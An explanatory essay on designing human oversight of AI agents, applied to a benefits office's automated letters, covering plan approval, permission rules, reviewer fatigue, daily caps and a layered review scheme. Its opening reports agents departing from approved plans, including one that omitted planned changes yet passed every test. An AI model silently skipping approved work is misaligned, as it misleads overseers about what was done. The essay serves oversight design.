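Agents don't always follow an approved plan. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the plans, they kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added with Waypoint and 11 of the 18 that developers had added in the normal mode. One agent left out the planned web and mobile changes, but its work still passed every test of the requested feature. Plan approval should therefore be followed by a check of what the agent did.

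At the benefits office, an agent might propose recalculating 40 awards with a new rent table. An official reviewing the plan could notice that the table applies from April, not March, and prevent 40 errors at once. But the official couldn't tell from the plan that one of the claimants had moved.

### Rules set in advance

A person could also set an agent's permissions before it starts work. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

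In Yan's study, people who judged each action blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted ones, while those who set rules blocked about 40 percent. The rules themselves did little harm, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so still had to decide later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions. Both groups felt equally in control. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan added participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, and no real money or data was at stake.

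The 60 percent is high for human approval. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that seven of Yan's 18 requests deserved a refusal, and the prompts described each action in plain language. A reviewer who often finds something wrong has a reason to keep looking. The office can apply this by sending officials fewer letters and choosing the doubtful ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that a permission request should make clear what an action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a preference, because the user may just be tired.

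### Helping reviewers stay alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for overseers who are tired or have lost their skills. The office could enforce breaks, rotate officials between reviewing and other work, and have them regularly write letters without the model. It could plant known errors in the queue and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. It could also make sure reviewers don't work for the manager who gains when letters go out quickly.

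The World Economic Forum article makes the same case for practice by comparing reviewers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. It recommends that employers require this practice rather than leave it to each worker. Motivation also matters, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops with experts who oversee AI. Reviewers who never learn whether their corrections helped anyone have little reason to keep looking for errors.

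These ideas are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues take them from other research and don't test them on people who oversee agents. They also suggest having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, which didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Pauses, rotation and practice might not help either. Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict has better support, since it raised accuracy in the fact-checking study.

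The office therefore has to measure whether its remedies work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how many errors people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether the system recovers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. But they warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. If the office required six minutes per letter, some reviewers would leave a letter open for six minutes without reading it.

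### Daily limits on cases

*The Supervision Paradox* (2026) proposes a hard limit on how many AI-assisted cases one person may approve in a day. It argues that people remain legally liable and human attention is limited, while AI output keeps growing. An organisation can control only the output, so it must keep that within what people can review. The paper also proposes a forced delay before the approve button works and a ban on approving many items at once.

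The argument is purely theoretical, and its author runs a company that advises on AI governance. A program can also do more of the reviewer's checking, such as recalculating every sum, than the paper assumes. The paper limits its claim to decisions that could cause large losses and that nobody can verify mechanically, so the claim is more plausible for refusals than for requests for payslips.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated reviewers who tire and found that sending them more requests helped up to a point, then made oversight worse. The study used 125 coding actions and AI personas instead of human judges, so its results don't show where that point is for an office.

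An official who takes a ten-minute break every hour has 400 minutes of work in an eight-hour day, enough for 66 letters at six minutes each. With two reviewers, the limit would be 132 letters, and if every letter needed approval, the other 1,868 would have to wait. A cap is therefore practical only if the office first decides which letters need approval. A cap also doesn't prevent deference, since the physicians in the heart-sound experiment deferred even though they had only 40 sounds to judge.

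The ban on bulk approval can be compatible with the view of Mitchell and colleagues, who want agents to finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole. An official should see one claimant's new award, payment and letter together, but shouldn't be able to approve 50 claimants' refusals with one click.

### A layered design for the letters

The office could divide a day's letters like this:

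| Letters | Number | Who decides | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests and grants | 1,900 | The system sends them; officials check 100 flagged letters and a random sample of 60 | 560 minutes |
| Refusals and demands for repayment | 95 | An official decides each case from the file | 950 minutes |
| Threats of legal action | 5 | An official proposes each one and a lawyer must agree | 200 minutes |

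If reviewers spend two minutes on a flag, six on a sampled letter, ten on a refusal or demand, and 40 on a threat, not counting the lawyer's time, the work takes 1,710 minutes a day. Two reviewers with proper breaks have only 800 minutes between them, which wouldn't even cover the refusals and demands. The office therefore needs five reviewers, compared with 30 if they spent six minutes reading every letter. Five reviewers would have 290 minutes left over, enough to write 19 letters a day by hand and keep up their skills.

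Having a person review every routine letter costs more than it saves. If 1 percent of letters contain an error that costs $50 to fix, and a reviewer catches half of these errors, reviewing a letter costs $3 and saves an average of $0.25. Programs can check the sums and deadlines, and officials have time to stop a bad batch before the evening post. A wrong deadline in a request for a payslip could still end a claim. To keep the loss from such an error small, the office should not close a claim for a missing document until an official has tried to contact the claimant.

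A person should approve refusals and demands for repayment. If one in 500 is badly wrong and an official catches half of those, a ten-minute review costing $5 pays for itself when the average loss from a bad error exceeds $5,000. The loss to somebody who could lose their flat is easily more than that. The official should hear any objection before the decision takes effect, and the AI should point to relevant pages without recommending an outcome.

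The system should never threaten legal action on its own. The model may help with the wording, but only an official can start the process, and the letter goes out only if a lawyer agrees. Requiring two people to agree will block some justified threats, but that does little harm because the office can write again next week, whereas an unjustified threat can frighten somebody into paying money they don't owe.

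Any letter that fails certain checks should also go to an official. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes such a system for written instructions about medicines. A person must review the text if it is too hard to read, contradicts the patient's medication data or omits a safety warning, while supervisors watch for trends across many texts. The benefits office could use the same checks to catch a letter that contradicts the file or leaves out the right to appeal. Jerry and colleagues have built the system but not tested it with users, so the office would have to find out how many bad letters the checks miss.

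The design depends on sorting the letters correctly. A letter that says "we have closed your case" is a refusal, even if the model labels it a routine update. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. The office should therefore sort letters by what happens in the payment system. If a payment stops or falls, or a claim ends without a payment, the letter goes to an official, whatever its label.

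Officials should approve everything at first, then phase out approval for routine letters, as Utah is doing with prescriptions. They may later find that they approve 99 percent of refusals and ask to stop reviewing those too, but the office should first test whether reviewers catch planted errors.
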